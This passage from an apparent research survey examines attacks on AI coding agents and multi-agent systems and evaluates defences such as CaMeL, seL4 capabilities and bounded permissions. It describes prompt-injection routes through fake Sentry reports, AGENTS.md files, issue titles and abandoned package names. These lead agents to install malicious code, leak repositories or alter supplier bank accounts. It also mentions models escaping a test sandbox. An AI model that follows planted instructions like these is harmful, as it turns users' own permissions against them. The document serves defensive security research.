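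The researchers wrote the tools themselves and used only fake credentials and local services. Their results therefore show what the seven frameworks allow but don't measure how often developers of real tools release malicious updates.

### Plugin4Shell

After someone reviews a plugin, a marketplace can pin it by recording a fingerprint of that exact version, and the agent is supposed to install nothing else. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that four widely used coding agents did not enforce pinning properly. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* names Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

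The agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the same request return different code, which the agent then installed and treated as the pinned version. This error occurred on the user's machine, so it could happen even if the marketplace did everything correctly. AIR therefore argues that marketplaces can limit the problem but only the makers of the agents can fully fix it.

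The fix is to compare the installed code with the pin and stop if they differ. Constantin (2026), in a news article also titled *Plugin4Shell*, describes it as a single line of code. As of September 21, Anthropic had fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

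AIR describes the flaw as "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to do anything during the attack. The attacker still needs control of the repository behind a plugin the victim uses, which is a considerable requirement. AIR's figure of "millions of agents affected" counts vulnerable installations, not break-ins. The company sells products that it says protected its customers from the flaw, so it has a commercial interest in making the danger sound large. But the fixes by Anthropic and OpenAI support its central finding.

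Those repairs did not close the tool update gap. Kan and colleagues' attack worked on both Claude Code 2.1.284 and Codex 0.159.3, which are newer than the repaired versions. Plugin4Shell concerned agents that failed to enforce a pin, whereas in the later experiments the agents accepted new code from a tool's normal release channel. Users need protection against both, because enforcing pins does not protect unpinned tools.

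### Searching an agent's own source code

Microsoft and AIR each traced one route in detail. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to search a whole agent for many kinds of flaw. They examined the runtime of OpenClaw, the personal agent whose sub-agents inherited hostile instructions in an experiment described earlier. The runtime is the code that builds prompts, reads the model's replies, starts tools and checks permissions.

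They derived their categories from STRIDE, a standard list of six kinds of threat to software. They excluded gaps in record-keeping, which they considered a separate concern, and denial of service, because auditors can usually observe resource exhaustion only while a program runs. The other four kinds gave them five categories of flaw, because they split tampering into tampering with prompts and tampering with the execution of tools.

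| Category | What the runtime fails to control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Outside text entering a prompt or memory | A folder's name becomes part of the agent's standing instructions |
| Tool and skill execution | Values that reach a shell, a file or an add-on loader | Part of a file name runs as a command |
| Permission and isolation | How far an action can reach | A tool opens files outside its permitted folder |
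| Network and communication | What leaves the machine, and where it goes | A password appears in a log |
| Authentication and authorisation | Who may use a function | The runtime acts without checking who asked |

AutoJack would fit two of these categories. Its missing login check is an authentication flaw, and its ability to start any program is a tool execution flaw.

Zhang and colleagues turned the categories into ClawAudit, a set of search rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two established programs that look for risky patterns in source code. The OpenClaw project published 602 security notices between January 31 and May 15, 2026, and the researchers could use the vulnerable code from 446 of them. They wrote the rules from the 229 usable notices published before April and tested them once on the 217 that came later.

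| Search program | Flaws found with standard rules | Flaws found with ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

The standard rules did badly because they were written mainly for websites, which rarely load add-ons or build prompts from folder names. Of the 15 reported flaws in which a file link leads out of a permitted area, Semgrep found none with the standard rules and 13 with the new ones. Both sets of new rules performed about as well on the later notices as on the earlier ones, so the researchers had not simply fitted them to known cases.

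The detection rates are based on a lenient standard, however. Zhang and colleagues count a flaw as found if the program flags anything in a file that the repair later changed, even an unrelated line. A rule that flags something in most files would therefore score well.

The rules produced many false alarms when the researchers searched the complete, current version of OpenClaw, which has 16,433 code files. Semgrep produced 3,473 warnings with the new rules and CodeQL produced 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 warnings from each tool and found three in each sample that matched the pattern the rule described, for a total of six out of 50, or 12% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 24%). At that rate, a developer would have to read about eight warnings to find a correct one, and even a correct warning does not prove that an attacker could exploit the code.

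The true share of correct warnings may be lower still, because the researchers spread their sample across the rules, and the rules that produced the most warnings yielded no correct ones. All six correct warnings came from narrow rules. Using only those would reduce false alarms, but it would probably also miss more flaws than the full set, which is what the detection rates in the table measure.

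ClawAudit was also weak at finding flaws where the code looks normal but developers left something out. The clearest example is a blocklist that lacks an entry, because pattern matching cannot determine what the list should contain. Even with the new rules, CodeQL found only half of the flaws of this kind. Such omissions matter in practice, since researchers reported in July 2026 that command filters had failed in 10 of 11 open-source agents.

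The notices also indicate what kinds of flaw people find in an agent's runtime. The largest group, 77 of the 446, let someone bypass an authorisation check, while 30 let outside input run as a command. The researchers also kept 23 notices about excessive resource use, because a missing size limit is visible in the code. These counts partly reflect what people chose to look for, so they do not reliably measure how common each flaw is.

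### Which flaws need more than one agent?

None of these flaws requires two agents to exchange a message. AutoJack affected software for building multi-agent systems, but one browsing agent on the same machine was enough to exploit it. The tool update gap and Plugin4Shell affect coding agents that people often use alone. ClawAudit's categories concern the boundary between one agent's runtime and everything outside it. In Yang and colleagues' terms, a multi-agent system inherits all of these weaknesses from its parts.

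A team of agents could still make some of these flaws worse. Magentic-One gives browsing and running programs to separate components, so the orchestrator normally has to call the executor before any code runs. An attack like AutoJack would bypass this step because a service outside the conversation starts the program. The orchestrator would not have chosen to run it, and the messages between agents would not record it. A malicious tool update could affect every agent that shares the tool, including sub-agents that inherit permission to use it. Both effects follow from how such systems work, but none of these studies measured them.

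Auditors have paid less attention to the code that connects agents. Zhang and colleagues tested only OpenClaw and expect their categories to need changes for components that coordinate several agents. The current categories cover whether a caller may use a function, but not whether another agent's report describes something that agent actually observed, which the systems in the Cornell experiments wrongly assumed.

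## Field tests and reported attacks on agents in use

There are three kinds of evidence about attacks on agents in everyday use. In field tests, researchers plant harmless code where working agents may find it and count the machines that run it. Investigators also find hostile files already in circulation, often without learning whether any agent acted on them. The strongest evidence is an attack with a confirmed victim. Flaws that researchers have demonstrated only on their own equipment, such as AutoJack, don't fit any of these categories.

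Most of the reports come from security companies, many of which sell protection for agents. These companies have little reason to publish tests in which the attack failed, and thefts that go unnoticed are never reported. The cases therefore show what has happened at least once, but not how often.

### Researchers' code on companies' machines

Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, a short guide to the site for AI agents. Software companies' guides often include installation instructions. If a package changes its name or a web domain expires, anyone may be able to register the name that the guide still recommends.

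Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reported in August on an Israeli start-up's test of this weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* names the start-up as Pandex. Pandex scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies, and found 8,265 guidance files. Of these, 120, each on a different site, pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. A site normally has at most two guidance files, a short one and a full one, so the fault affected roughly 2% to 3% of the sites that had any. Tom's Hardware gives a total of 8,565 files and counts 237 outdated or mistaken references to packages, which could be consistent with 120 files because one file can contain several references.

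The researchers registered a handful of the unclaimed names and published packages under them. Each package made the machine that ran it report to the researchers' server which programs had started the installation. The first report came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware, and one from a Fortune 500 company arrived within the hour. A few dozen more followed from start-ups and other large companies. The reports showed that Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, had been involved in the installations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research did not respond to Ars Technica's requests for comment before publication.

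This is good evidence that agents inside companies install code from unknown owners, because the researchers neither chose the companies nor configured the agents. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents read the same guides and installed nothing. Some of the few dozen contacts may not have come from agents, so that figure is an upper limit on the number agents caused. In one of the containment failures described earlier, a package published by Anthropic's model ran on 15 outside systems, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that one of them was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware.

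Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, as saying that agents treat vendors' documentation as "ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question it either. The instruction was legitimate when the vendor wrote it, but an attacker who later claims the abandoned name it refers to can inject code without injecting any prompt. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would therefore find nothing.

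### Agentjacking

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, published on June 9, 2026, describes a test in which the researchers wrote the misleading text themselves. The test involved Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Websites that use Sentry often contain a public key that lets visitors' browsers send in reports, so a stranger can use the key to send a fake one. An agent connected to Sentry through MCP receives the fake report along with the real ones.

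Tenet's reports contained text laid out like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix the open errors, the agent followed the advice and ran Tenet's package with the developer's permissions. According to Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, agents ran it even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. The Cornell attack exploited the same misplaced trust in reports, but Tenet's involved a single agent without an orchestrator.

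Tenet found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys. Sentry intends these keys to be public, and an organisation is at risk only if a developer there lets an agent act on the reports. The number of successful attacks is less clear, because accounts of the study disagree about what "more than 100" refers to. Tenet applies it to agents in controlled testing, with confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Muncaster applies it to real-world targets, and SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* applies it to companies. CPO Magazine describes one injected report that reportedly took over all the coding agents at a Fortune 100 company.

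Muncaster also reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. If that rate and the 100 successes came from the same trials, Tenet made about 118 attempts. But the rate may come from separate laboratory runs, in which case it is weak evidence about agents in companies.

Tenet warns that an attacker could use the same route to steal cloud keys and reach private source code. CPO Magazine found it unclear whether any attacker had used the technique.

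Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on June 3, and Sentry added a content filter. CPO Magazine reports that, according to Tenet, Sentry considers the root cause technically impossible to fix and recommends that users put protective software between the service and their agents. Tenet has released a free tool for this purpose. Sentry leaves protection to users, as did the MCP maintainers who answered Zhang and colleagues.

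### The file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents read instruction files from the folder in which they start, commonly in the AGENTS.md format. Codex and Cursor use this format, and since September 2026 Claude Code has also read it in folders that lack a file in Claude's own format, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). Google Cloud warns that such files can affect security without containing exploit code, because they influence which tools an agent uses and which other files it trusts.

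On October 22, 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a hostile AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but near the end it contained an instruction for the agent to install a package already known to be malicious. The agent tried to install it, and Forever's monitoring stopped the installation before any code ran. Because the file was genuine but no harm was confirmed, the case belongs with material in circulation.

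Nobody knows how the file reached the folder. Forever says a website may have saved it there, because a web page can set a file's name and download it without a click. An agent that starts in the folder then treats the file as the user's own instructions. The security engineer Marc David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the technology news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they displayed a notification, while Brave asked for approval. The route therefore exists, but there is no evidence that anyone used it against this customer.

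Forever also ran the file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine and reports that the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. In most of them, the researchers replaced the malicious package with a program that opens a calculator. They ran the malicious package itself only once. Attacks on Claude Code worked in about half of attempts, but David points out that this was a different test. Forever wrote a separate file for that test and tried to obtain a login token, so the two percentages cannot be used to compare the products.

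It is also unclear how much harm the real package would have done. The planted file relied on a macOS feature, but David describes the package as part of a campaign that delivers malware to Windows machines.

Forever's estimates of how many people are exposed should be read with caution. In its summary of findings, Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. In a note for executives in the same post, it says that half is the share of companies where employees run these assistants at all. Both figures count companies, so a company with one such employee counts as much as a company with a thousand. KIberblick adds that nobody has independently checked the numbers and that the post also advertises Forever's monitoring product.

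Forever sees nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. David advises users to start agents only in folders they control, which breaks this attack chain regardless of what the agent does with the file.

### How much hostile material is in circulation?

Other files like the Downloads file have been reported. In the week of October 27, the software security company JFrog reported 42 repositories (shared project folders) with malicious AGENTS.md files, according to Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026). A developer who copies one of these repositories and starts an agent in it exposes the agent to the planted file. The count does not show how many developers copied the repositories or whether their agents followed the files' instructions.

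On December 5, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a larger count of 531 domains that served an identical file to coding agents. Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file* describes the file as a skill, a package of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of job. The instructions are presented as a backup routine and direct the agent to copy a project's entire committed history to an unfamiliar server. Of the 523 hosts with a recorded address, 521 were in two neighbouring address ranges of one hosting provider. That suggests a single operator, so the 531 domains are better read as one campaign than as 531 attacks.

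Unit 42 does not know whether any agent followed the instructions, and it has not connected to the server. An agent that complied would have disclosed the project's code. The skill supplies no new program to run, so this is prompt injection without injected code.

There is much less evidence of real hostile use of llms.txt files. webhosting.today (2026) surveyed the web-hosting industry in June and found such files on 110 of the 589 domains that gave a definite answer. None of the 110 files carried a digital signature, and a search-optimisation plug-in had generated 28 of them, so some site owners may not know what theirs contain. webhosting.today knew of no documented case of a tampered file in circulation. Two months later, Ars Technica reported that at least one site directed visitors to live malware, but attributed this to a misconfiguration. That is consistent with Pandex's argument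 that an attacker can exploit an outdated guide without altering it.

Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, also reports a "big rise" in suspicious and malicious toolsets for agents, citing researchers at the security company ESET. The total number of toolsets has probably grown too, so this rise alone does not mean that users are more likely to pick a malicious one.

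### Cline: from an issue title to an official update

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers accept problem reports from the public. On January 28, 2026, an attacker submitted a report whose title looked like a complaint about performance but contained an instruction to install a package. According to an analysis by Grith, quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), the attacker then exploited several more vulnerabilities to get a malicious package into Cline's nightly release process. Cline's users received it as an official update.

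The update installed a second agent on developers' machines, which Grith says the developer "never evaluated, never configured, and never consented to". Grith calls this the supply-chain equivalent of a confused deputy. The developers had given Cline authority to act for them, and the compromised Cline passed that authority to the second agent. Installing the agent without authorisation was harmful regardless of what it did afterwards.

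The attacker needed an agent to get in, because an instruction in a title has no effect unless a model reads it and acts on it. The later steps were more conventional. An attacker who had stolen the project's publishing credentials could have released the same update without deceiving any model, and users' machines would likewise have accepted it because it came through the official channel. Kan and colleagues tested this tool update gap in the laboratory.

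### Miasma: a worm that did not need an agent

In June 2026, a worm called Miasma spread through npm (the public registry for JavaScript software) and GitHub. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) counts 57 malicious npm packages, in at least 286 versions. The attacker also pushed changes directly into GitHub source repositories without permission, so the owners of those repositories are confirmed victims.

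SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* reports that the worm planted the same starter program in settings files for seven products. Three are the AI coding tools Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. The other four are the editor VS Code and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler, all of which long predate coding agents. Such settings can make a product run a command when someone opens a folder or installs a project's packages. The attack breaks the assumption that opening a project is as safe as looking at it. It doesn't require prompt injection, so using a model that resists prompt injection offers no protection.

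Some coverage nevertheless focused on AI agents. AI Productivity, relaying an Ars Technica report of June 8, describes 73 Microsoft packages that started a self-copying password stealer as soon as an AI agent opened them. If this was Miasma, as the timing and behaviour suggest, an ordinary editor could also have started it, so developers without AI tools were at risk too. Agents gave the worm more ways to start and may have helped it spread faster by opening more projects than a person would.

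The package counts show how widely the attacker distributed the code, but not how many passwords it stole or on how many machines a coding agent started it. SafeDep sells tools that block malicious packages inside coding agents, so it has a reason to stress that part of the threat, but its own list of seven products is the best evidence that the threat is broader.

### Spread between agents, and outages

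In both confirmed attacks, the hostile material travelled through software distribution channels, not through messages between agents working on a shared task. Miasma copied itself from project to project through packages and repositories, and the Cline attack used one agent to install another.

Repositories could also carry an infection from one agent to another. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* demonstrated this with planted text that takes over a developer's coding agent, which then infects the developer's other repositories. When a second developer's agent works on one of those, it is taken over too and infects more repositories. AgentHopper was a research project with a built-in safety switch. The agents it linked belonged to different people and were connected only through the repositories.

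Among the files in circulation, the one Forever found came closest to an attack through several agents. It contained instructions for Codex to start a second session with fewer restrictions and to change settings that later sessions in any folder would load. Forever stopped the agent on the customer's machine before any code ran, so Codex carried out these steps only in the company's own tests.

None of these attacks or field tests involved a reported outage. The attackers mostly sought passwords, source code or a foothold on developers' machines, and an outage would have drawn attention to them. The researchers who ran the field tests counted the machines that executed their code but did not measure whether the agents finished their users' tasks.

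## Trials of defences

In the sales example, a defence can act when the file reader brings in outside text, when one component calls another, when the executor runs a program, or after something has gone wrong. Researchers have tested defences at the first three points much more than at the last. Many trials use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent an office, banking, messaging or travel task and plants an attacker's instruction in what its tools return. None of those tools runs programs, so AgentDojo measures how well a defence prevents unauthorised actions. Its results apply to injected code only if running the code would itself require an unauthorised call.

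### Before content is trusted

The most direct defence is to scan incoming text for hostile instructions. An and colleagues tried a trained detector on three coding teams, and it did not reduce hijacking in any of them. They attribute this to the way agents communicate, because a compromised agent relies on the trust of other agents and its messages can look exactly like ordinary work. Attackers can often get past a defence that relies on a model's judgement by adapting to it.

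The CaMeL defence splits an agent between a planning model and a reading model. An interpreter runs the planner's program, records where each value came from and can check every tool call against a policy, so CaMeL does not need to recognise hostile text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of planted text that alters a recipient's address. The text cannot add a step to the plan, and the interpreter can block a tool call that would send private data to the new address.

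Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that hostile text regains its influence when one protected agent copies it into another's instructions. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits every call between agents into two channels. The first carries a plain-language instruction that the receiving agent's planner reads, and the second carries values from tools, which the planner can refer to by name but cannot read. The interpreter rejects any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output.

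The researchers measured security on their multi-agent version of AgentDojo. They measured usefulness mainly on 112 harmless questions about industrial equipment, with an orchestrator distributing the questions among four specialist agents. The table shows averages across five models, except in the last column, which averages only the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Points of task success lost, five models | Points lost, two strongest |
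|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 | 13.4 |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 | 14.3 |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all attacks. In 4,745 runs, adding the protocol stopped about nine more, all of which had crossed from one agent to another in the way it was designed to prevent. The protocol's guarantee also depends on the interpreter, which can miss some indirect dependencies and label a value as trusted when hostile data influenced it.

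Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner writes its program before it has seen any data. If a tool's result shows that another step is necessary, an ordinary agent adds the step, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. In some runs, a specialist could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, which the orchestrator's program then used.

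The success rates may understate this drawback. In one published run, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The orchestrator's program contained praise for the first site's "clean design" before any agent had opened the site. Apart from the planted instruction, the page contained only a line of text and an email address. Peters-Gill and colleagues present the run as a completed task.

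The sales summary would raise the same difficulty. The coder needs the column names, which come from the untrusted file, and later the error message, which depends on the file's contents. Multi-CaMeL would withhold both from the coder's planner. The planner could have the reading model extract the column names in a fixed format, but it would have to plan the repair in advance, without the error message. Even with a perfectly protected plan, the total would be wrong if the attacker had altered the figures.

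Rules about how data may flow through a plan can prevent more attacks, but they also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. *SPA* (2026) tests agents that plan before they read. In the most useful configuration, only four of 949 attacks succeeded, all in banking tasks. Tracking data flows stopped those four as well but reduced clean task success from 53% to 29%. About half of the runs ended in a refusal, typically because the agent tried to pass one tool's untrusted output to another tool that accepts only trusted values, which is a routine step in ordinary work.

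### When one component calls another

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) applies capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, to teams of agents. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel whose developers have proved, for certain configurations, that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. The team's designer writes a policy file listing which tools each agent may call and which other agents it may hand work to. Software converts the list into capabilities before the system starts, and the kernel blocks every other call. The kernel also identifies the calling agent to each tool, so a hijacked agent cannot pose as another.

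Alhindi tested the restrictions on a single GPT-4o-mini agent in AgentDojo's banking and messaging tasks, running each case three times. The model could see every tool in both conditions, but in one it held capabilities only for the tools the task required.

| Outcome | All tools permitted | Only the task's tools permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded (249 cases) | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed without an attack (37 tasks) | 68% | 58% |
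| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |

The kernel blocked all 2,095 calls that the manipulated model made to forbidden tools. The ten-point loss in clean task success is not statistically significant, but a real loss of that size could easily go undetected in a trial of only 37 tasks. Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's own solutions. A designer who has to set permissions before knowing the task would grant broader ones, so more attacks would succeed.

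Every attack that got through used only permitted tools. About half paid the attacker with the payment tool that the agent needed for paying a bill. A capability for sending money does not restrict who receives it. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) adds checks on the destination and purpose of an action. In a trial without live models, these checks blocked 88.9% of harmful AgentDojo goals and left 93.8% of user tasks intact. Five of the six wrongly refused tasks involved a new user whose address appeared on a web page but not in the approved directory. Letting agents add such addresses would restore those tasks but would also give an attacker a way to add one.

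The same limit applies to injected code in the sales summary. The orchestrator needs the coder and the executor for this job, so a false status report can lead it to the executor through permitted calls. Call restrictions would prevent that hijacking in a job that requires no programming, if the system sets permissions for each job rather than once for the whole team.

Permissions that look safe for each agent can still be dangerous in combination. Meta's Rule of Two recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted input (U), it can reach private data (P), or it can change something or send information out (C). Alhindi extends the rule to a team. Let R(U) be the agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and R(P) the agents that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if

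some agent a in both R(U) and R(P) has property C

Alhindi applied this check to a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. Each agent followed the rule on its own, but four broke it within the team because text from supplier emails could reach them through messages or a shared ledger. Consistent with this, a hostile note in a genuine-looking invoice reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 live test runs, and in seven of them the coordinator changed the supplier's bank account.

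Alhindi then replaced the agent that read emails with a simple parser that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The note reached no agent in another 40 runs. That result alone would be compatible with a rate of up to 7%, but the design is a stronger reason for confidence because no model reads the email any more. With the parser, the team can no longer answer a supplier's question or summarise a complaint.

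### Permissions that shrink with each handover

Where agents delegate to other agents, a sub-agent should receive less authority than its parent. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, represents an agent's authority as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of resources it may use, A the kinds of action, D the classes of data, and X the forbidden combinations of actions. When authority passes from one agent to another, the new scope is

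(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent keeps only the permissions found in both its parent's scope and its own role. It inherits the prohibitions of both, and budgets can only shrink. A gateway outside the model applies these rules, so in the sales example, a file reader without permission to run programs could not pass that permission to a sub-agent.

The forbidden combinations consist of actions that are each harmless alone. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send external email, but not to do both in one session. Muruaga tested the worst case, in which the model makes the attacker's tool call, by inserting that call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Without the defence, data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of attack and the kind of task, and with it in none. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0% and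 other unauthorised changes from 90.5% to 12.1%.

The gateway's protection depends on a complete list of combinations. In another benchmark, leaving out a single pair raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. An attacker can also evade the gateway by reading the file in one session and sending it in the next, because the gateway keeps no record of earlier sessions. The evidence for longer chains of delegation is a proof and 99 scripted scenarios, not attacks on live teams.

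Task success fell by 13.9 points, or by 8.6 points when Muruaga simulated human approval of sensitive actions. The smaller figure does not account for the delays and mistakes of real approvers.

Least privilege also applies to information. In their position paper on security principles, Zhang and colleagues separate a persistent agent, which knows the user's preferences and personal details, from temporary agents that deal with outside services. Another component gives each temporary agent only the details its task requires, and the system discards the agent afterwards. A hostile instruction can still make the agent misuse those details during the task, but it should not carry over to the next one.

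### When code runs

If hostile code reaches the executor, isolation determines what it can access. The sales program needs only one input file and somewhere to write its result. Without network access or stored passwords, hostile code could still falsify the totals but could not send the file to anyone. Blocking network access would also stop a legitimate program from downloading a missing software package. Operators therefore make exceptions, which need as much protection as the sandbox. Alhindi notes that OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in the package service, which was the environment's only connection to the outside.

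Agent frameworks typically run all their agents and tools in one process, so code that takes over one component gains the authority of all of them. Alhindi's design puts each agent and tool in a separate compartment. To simulate an attacker's code inside an agent, he replaced the model with a script that made every call the attack required. This is a harder test of the defence than trying to fool a model, and it is closer to injected code. With all tools permitted, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. With only the task's tools permitted, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks and 67 succeeded. The prototype ran on an emulator in a configuration that the kernel's proofs do not cover, so the trial did not test those proofs.

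Another option is to check a program before releasing it to the executor. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a system that tries again when a check rejects its output, which lets it complete many tasks that a simple block would end. In the paper's AgentDojo trial, which tests tool calls rather than programs, no attack succeeded in 2,240 runs and the system completed 73% of the tasks. It also completed 73% of 120 tasks run without an attack. The undefended system completed only 9 of those 120, too few to show how much the defence reduces task completion.

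Checks on tool updates stop an approved program from silently becoming a different one, but the update experiments showed that they either require a fresh review each time or block many legitimate updates. They also do not control what an unchanged tool returns, and the attacker in *Persistent Billable State* raised costs through such output.

The limits tested in that study restrict the amount of work, whatever its purpose. Zhang and colleagues found that a monitor for abnormal growth in the prompt was responsible for most of the early stopping. Without it, the other limits stopped five of the six kinds of attack two to four turns later, after the attacker had run up 4.2 to 14.7 times the cost. The monitor interrupted only two of 1,050 harmless runs.

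Spending caps can be more wasteful. A fixed cap of $0.10 interrupted nine of 24 longer jobs, each after the agent had reached nine of its ten milestones. The user would have paid for most of the job without getting a finished result. When the system released more money as it verified progress, 22 jobs finished instead of 13. But this system could spend up to $0.16, so the larger budget may explain the improvement.

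These limits might miss a runaway program, but seL4 can also ration processor time. Each agent in Alhindi's system has its own allowance of processor time, and a tool runs on the allowance of the agent that calls it, so an agent that floods a shared tool with calls uses up only its own time. Alhindi did not measure performance, so it is unknown how well this protects the other agents or how much it slows harmless work.

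### After the damage

In the seven accounts runs that ended with a false bank account on file, no money went to the attacker, because the team had approved each invoice before the change. If a supervisor had stopped the coordinator at that point, the false account would still have been in the list, and the next payment would have gone to it. In one of the seven runs, the coordinator had also replaced the accounts of two suppliers that the hostile email did not mention, so correcting only the obvious entry would have left those two wrong.

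Yang and colleagues propose five criteria for judging a defence. The table applies them to the call restrictions in Alhindi's system and shows what is missing.

| Criterion | Call restrictions fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| Path target: which route to harm does the defence block? | Calls to tools and agents outside the permitted list |
| Observation: what can it see? | Who calls what, but not whether a payment is correct |
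| Intervention: what can it change, and when? | It refuses a call beforehand and can stop a running agent |
| Trust boundary: what must stay trustworthy? | The kernel, the policy file, the supervisor, the tools and the connection to the model |
| Recovery: what can it repair? | Nothing by itself, though its records identify the agent that acted |

A defence can do well on the first four and still leave the system damaged. According to Yang and colleagues, repair requires finding everything that descends from the original compromise, revoking inherited authority, repairing stored state, and verifying that the system is secure again.

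If hostile code in the sales file stole a password, the operators have to change it and revoke any accounts or access keys the attacker created with it. They also have to restore the task ledger and shared memory from a copy made before the file arrived, because a later copy would bring back the false "fact". Restoring the earlier copy discards any legitimate work added since.

Copied code is harder to find because it may be in a saved program, an add-on or the memory of a sub-agent that started before anyone noticed the problem. The OpenClaw demonstration described earlier left a program that ran again after a restart, and deleting the original instruction would not have removed it. Investigators therefore need to know what each agent read, wrote and started, as well as what the user finally received.

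Muruaga's gateway refuses any action it cannot record. Each record contains a cryptographic hash of the previous one, so altering or deleting a record in the middle of the log leaves a mismatch. Removing the most recent records leaves no mismatch unless the operator has stored the latest hash elsewhere. The log contains actions but not the text that influenced them, so it cannot by itself identify every contaminated summary.

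A system can reduce how much needs repair by working on disposable copies of its state. In *APPA* (2026), an agent that needs to read untrusted material starts a temporary branch from its current state. The branch can return only information in a fixed form, and the parent's state stays unchanged. Discarding the branch cannot reverse effects outside the system, such as a sent email or a leaked file.

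Yang and colleagues find that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment. None of the trials described here measured how long a compromised team of agents took to work correctly again, or how much hostile material remained after the repair.

### Will better models make these measures unnecessary?

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-agent AgentDojo test without any added protection. CaMeL therefore could not improve its resistance, and it lowered the model's success on ordinary tasks. An operator using such a model for low-stakes work could reasonably decide to leave CaMeL out.

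Larger tests give less reason for confidence. Muruaga cites a competition with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 frontier models obeyed planted instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at the lowest rate, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 tries if the attempts were independent. More capable models are not always more resistant, either. In An and colleagues' tests of older models, GPT-4o was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-4o-mini to all three kinds of attack.

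Many of the flaws that auditors found also give a model no chance to refuse. Limits outside the model still work in those cases if they cover the tool or service involved.

Strict defences may reduce task success less as models improve. The two strongest models lost much less task success under CaMeL than the average model did, although the loss did not shrink steadily with capability. A more capable planner can anticipate more possible outcomes and write a program that handles them.

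### Do strict limits defeat the purpose of using agents?

People use agents largely because they can respond to what they find, and several of the trials support the objection that defensive rules reduce this flexibility. How much an agent loses depends on how precisely the rule identifies a dangerous action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent. The agent completed 83.7% of harmless tasks with only the benchmark's built-in defence, 62.5% under a policy that checked where the values in each action came from, and 33.2% under a stricter policy that refused any consequential action once the agent had encountered untrusted content.

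*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that considers the security policy when planning and looks for a plan that will not trigger a refusal. It needed less human intervention than agents that did not plan around the checks, and it completed at least as many tasks. The cap on tool calls in *Persistent Billable State* likewise stopped interrupting long workflows once it applied only to abnormal growth.

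Some jobs need little flexibility. The accounts team performs the same steps for every invoice, so its designer can fix the permissions and check the whole team beforehand. That check does not cover a system that creates new agents while it runs, although shrinking permissions can still limit what those agents do. The sales summary is closer to the accounts team, since a fixed plan could read the file, extract the column names and run the calculation without network access. A fixed plan would not be enough if the user asked why sales had fallen, because the agent would have to decide what to read next from what it had just read.
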